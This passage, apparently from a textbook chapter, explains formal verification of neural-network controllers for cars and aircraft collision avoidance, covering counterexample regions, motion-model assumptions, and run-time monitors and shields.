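Before checking any network, Prebet and colleagues found that the "brake" action in their simulator, highway-env, could make the car accelerate. The action lowered a target speed by 5 m/s. If the car was travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" reduced the target to 15 m/s and the car sped up to reach it. A proof about the written specification would not have applied to such a car. They switched the simulator to direct braking and acceleration and trained a new network.

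According to Prebet and colleagues' slides on the study, that network had no crashes in 1,000 simulated runs under default traffic. NCubeV still found that the network violated the claim. The researchers then trained a smaller network on data with more emergency braking, and NCubeV found violations in that one too.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 2 with 256 ReLUs each | 2 with 16 ReLUs each |
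| Cars covered by the check | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Time to list all counterexample regions | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes from these regions, default traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes from these regions, braking traffic | 3,593 | 8,713 |
| Crashes in 1,000 sampled runs, braking traffic | 996 | 0 |

A *counterexample region* is a set of inputs, bounded by flat faces, in which the network's action violates the claim. NCubeV lists every such region with one representative input for each, so the times in the table are for producing the complete list. Deciding only whether the claim holds often takes less time.

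The crash counts come from simulations that started at these representative inputs. In default traffic, the car ahead follows the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula developed to study congestion that rarely produces hard braking. In braking traffic, the car ahead makes an emergency stop. An unsafe action does not always end in a crash, because the car ahead may not brake or the network's next decision may correct the error. For the first network, braking would have avoided all 538 crashes in default traffic.

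None of these counts is a crash rate for ordinary driving. The solver picked the starting points because the network acts unsafely there, and each region contributes one starting point regardless of its size. The last row of the table instead counts crashes in runs with starting states sampled from the invariant, where a safe controller could have avoided every crash. The first network crashed in 99.6 per cent of these runs when the car ahead braked, although it had no crashes in default traffic.

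The larger counts also do not mean that the second network is worse, because its check covered more cars and assumed that b and B were both exactly 5 m/s², whereas the first network's braking test used the weaker guaranteed deceleration. The second network did much better in sampled runs, but its 1,000 crash-free runs did not reveal any of its 11,059 unsafe regions.

Prebet and colleagues attribute the failures largely to the training environment. Cars ahead rarely braked hard, the simulator started encounters from only a small part of the permitted states, and the network learned to rely on maximum braking force. For the second network, they began 80 per cent of training encounters inside the invariant and gave each car a 15 per cent chance of starting an emergency stop at each decision.

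The simulator's arithmetic caused one group of crashes that seemed to contradict the proof. The simulated car crashed even when it made an emergency stop, which happened from 181 of the second network's starting points in default traffic and 40 in braking traffic. The simulator calculates motion in short steps. With finer steps, these crashes disappeared, but almost all of those caused by the network remained. If a simulator moves a car throughout each 0.1 s step at the speed it had when the step began, for example, a car braking from 30 m/s travels 1.5 m too far. With 0.01 s steps, the error is 0.15 m.

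Neither network passed, so the study proved only the general controller safe. A successful solver run would have completed the argument, but no tool would have checked that the two proofs fit together. Daggitt and colleagues point out that earlier work with KeYmaera X and NCubeV also combined the two proofs by hand, so they extended the Vehicle language to pass its specifications to several theorem provers.

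### Safe regions for aircraft advisories

A car can usually fall back on braking, but an aircraft has to choose between climbing and descending, and either can be wrong. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues worked out where each vertical advisory is acceptable, using VerticalCAS, a simplified system with nine advisories such as "climb at least 1,500 ft/min".

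An advisory is *safeable* if the aircraft can follow it for one second and still avoid the intruder by then switching to the strongest available climb or descent. The network must never give an unsafeable advisory when a safeable one exists. If it meets this requirement and the encounter starts in a safeable state, the aircraft always avoids the intruder. The safeable states therefore serve as an invariant.

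The borders of these regions are curved, so Julian and colleagues replaced them with straight lines that enlarged the unsafe side, then cut the regions into slices that Reluplex could check. Reluplex found a counterexample for 3,957 of the 42,032 queries, or about 9.4 per cent. The straight lines do not seem to be the reason, because the number of counterexamples stayed the same in a separate test with lines that shrank the unsafe region instead.

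About two thirds of the counterexamples were for "clear of conflict". Some of these were real faults in which the network gave no warning although a collision was close. Many others lay on the border between two advisories. Where the regions for climbing and descending meet at a single point, the network would have to switch exactly there, and a trained approximation will nearly always miss slightly. Julian and colleagues consider this requirement too strict and propose checking only states in which at least two advisories are safeable.

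The later reachability study by Julian and Kochenderfer avoids the need to switch at an exact point. They divided the states of VerticalCAS into 653,600 cells and used a solver to find every advisory the network could give in each cell. Starting from the cells in which an encounter can begin, they moved the reachable cells forward one second at a time and added newly arriving intruders at the edges. They continued after the countdown to the loss of horizontal separation ended, and the set of reachable cells stopped changing 29 seconds later. The set was then an invariant, meaning that every next state was already in it. It contained no near mid-air collision, so the guarantee has no time limit.

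This guarantee depends on how precisely the pilot follows the advisory. The proof assumes the intruder flies level and allows the ownship's vertical acceleration to differ from the expected value by up to 5 ft/s². At that limit, the smallest vertical separation when the countdown ends is 101 ft, just above the 100 ft that defines a near mid-air collision. At 6 ft/s², the separation falls to 12 ft and the proof fails.

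The proof for HorizontalCAS tolerates much less deviation from the assumed motion. The system's score table allows for an intruder turning at up to 1 degree per second, but the proof required the intruder to fly straight and the ownship to turn at exactly the assumed rates. For networks that gave more alerts, the proof allowed deviations of 0.2 degrees per second. Early proof attempts failed when both aircraft had the same speed. The method cannot guarantee safety against an intruder that is at least as fast and agile as the ownship, since such an intruder could chase it.

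### Cruise control with two motion models

Changing the motion model can reverse a result even when the network stays the same. In *NNV* (2020), a paper on the verification tool of that name, Tran, Yang and colleagues checked a network for adaptive cruise control. The lead vehicle starts about 60 m ahead and suddenly brakes at 5 m/s², while the controlled car is travelling at 30 to 30.5 m/s. For the next five seconds, the distance between them must stay above 10 m plus 1.4 seconds of travel at the controlled car's current speed, a total of 52 m at 30 m/s.

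| Initial speed of the lead vehicle | Linear motion model | Motion model with friction |
|---|---|---|
| 27 to 30 m/s | Safe | Unsafe |
| 24 to 27 m/s | Unsafe | Unsafe |

"Unsafe" here means that the car came closer than the required distance, not that it crashed. "Safe" covers only the five seconds analyzed, but a vehicle that brakes at 5 m/s² from 27 m/s needs at least 5.4 seconds to stop.

Tran and colleagues attribute the difference to friction, since the network had trained on the linear model. But at 30 m/s, friction slows a car by only about 0.045 m/s², or roughly half a metre over five seconds, and it slows the following car as well. The change from the linear model's 0.1 s time steps to continuous motion may also have contributed. In either case, the "safe" verdict no longer held after a small change in how the cars' motion was modelled.

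### Run-time monitors and fallback actions

When a proof covers only some states or actions, a *run-time monitor* can check during operation whether the vehicle is still within the range the proof covers. The simplest kind works like the backup system in the previous section. Whenever the current input lies outside the verified region, the monitor triggers a *fallback action*, such as braking or switching to a simpler controller with its own proof.

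A monitor that checks only the current input can raise the alarm too late. If the monitor for the braking model tests only whether the car can still stop, it accepts (40, 25), where the model keeps the car's speed unchanged. At the next decision the gap is 27.5 m, and the monitor raises the alarm when no action can prevent the crash. The monitor must therefore test the proposed action and switch to the fallback while the fallback can still prevent a crash. It must also allow for measurement error by considering every true state that could have produced the reading. Dong and colleagues do this with a small linear program that leaves out the networks and takes 1.4 milliseconds on average.

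Prebet and colleagues tested two ways of responding to an unsafe action. Their monitor replaces it with braking, while their *shield* replaces it with the network's highest-ranked action that passes the test. They ran each version 1,000 times from starting states inside the invariant. The reward is the simulator's own measure of driving performance.

| First network | Default traffic: reward | Default traffic: crashes | Braking traffic: reward | Braking traffic: crashes |
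|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 17.63 | 0% | 5.44 | 99.6% |
| With monitor | 16.72 | 0% | 16.47 | 0% |
| With shield | 17.63 | 0% | 16.47 | 0% |

Both methods eliminated the crashes in braking traffic. In default traffic, the monitor reduced the reward by about 5 per cent, while the shield did not reduce it. The shield could hold the car's speed steady when accelerating was unsafe but braking was unnecessary. It did so in 6.3 per cent of time steps, while the monitored car never did.

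No action is guaranteed to be safe outside the invariant. A car can still brake to reduce the impact, but an aircraft has no equally obvious fallback. Julian and Kochenderfer instead added a rule to VerticalCAS that blocks a second reversal of the advice. This rule let them prove safety even with the three-second pilot delay described earlier.

### Testing the motion model during operation

All these guarantees assume that the vehicles move as the motion model predicts. Critics can fairly object that the proof only moves the uncertainty from the network to the physics. If the car ahead brakes harder than B, or a wet road reduces the controlled car's deceleration below b, the highway theorem does not apply.

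One reply is that a monitor can test the motion model too. It compares each observed change with the changes that the model permits, and treats any other change as a sign that the guarantee no longer holds. In the braking example, the closing speed should stay constant while the car keeps its speed. If the closing speed rises, the vehicle ahead is braking and the assumption is false.

Sensor error limits how quickly a monitor can detect a violation of the motion model. If each speed reading may be wrong by 0.5 m/s, two readings can differ by 1 m/s even when the speed has not changed. A vehicle braking at 8 m/s² changes the closing speed by only 0.8 m/s in a tenth of a second, so the monitor cannot distinguish the braking from sensor error. After half a second the change is 4 m/s and the monitor can detect it, but if the closing speed started at 18 m/s, the braking distance has grown from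 about 20 to 30 m. It is safer to include hard braking in the motion model from the start, as the highway study does, and use the monitor for rarer violations. A test of the motion model may also miss sensor faults, such as the lost laser beams that made the racing car crash.

The highway study shows how difficult the reply is to carry out. The shield was meant to intervene only while the traffic matched the motion model. In early experiments, the simulator departed from that model so often that this test would have switched the shield off in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore tested only whether the current state lies in the invariant, and widened the invariant's speed limits because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside them. The shielded car did not crash in 1,000 runs in each kind of traffic. This is good evidence, but the proof alone does not explain the result, because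 the simulated cars did not always move as the proof assumes.
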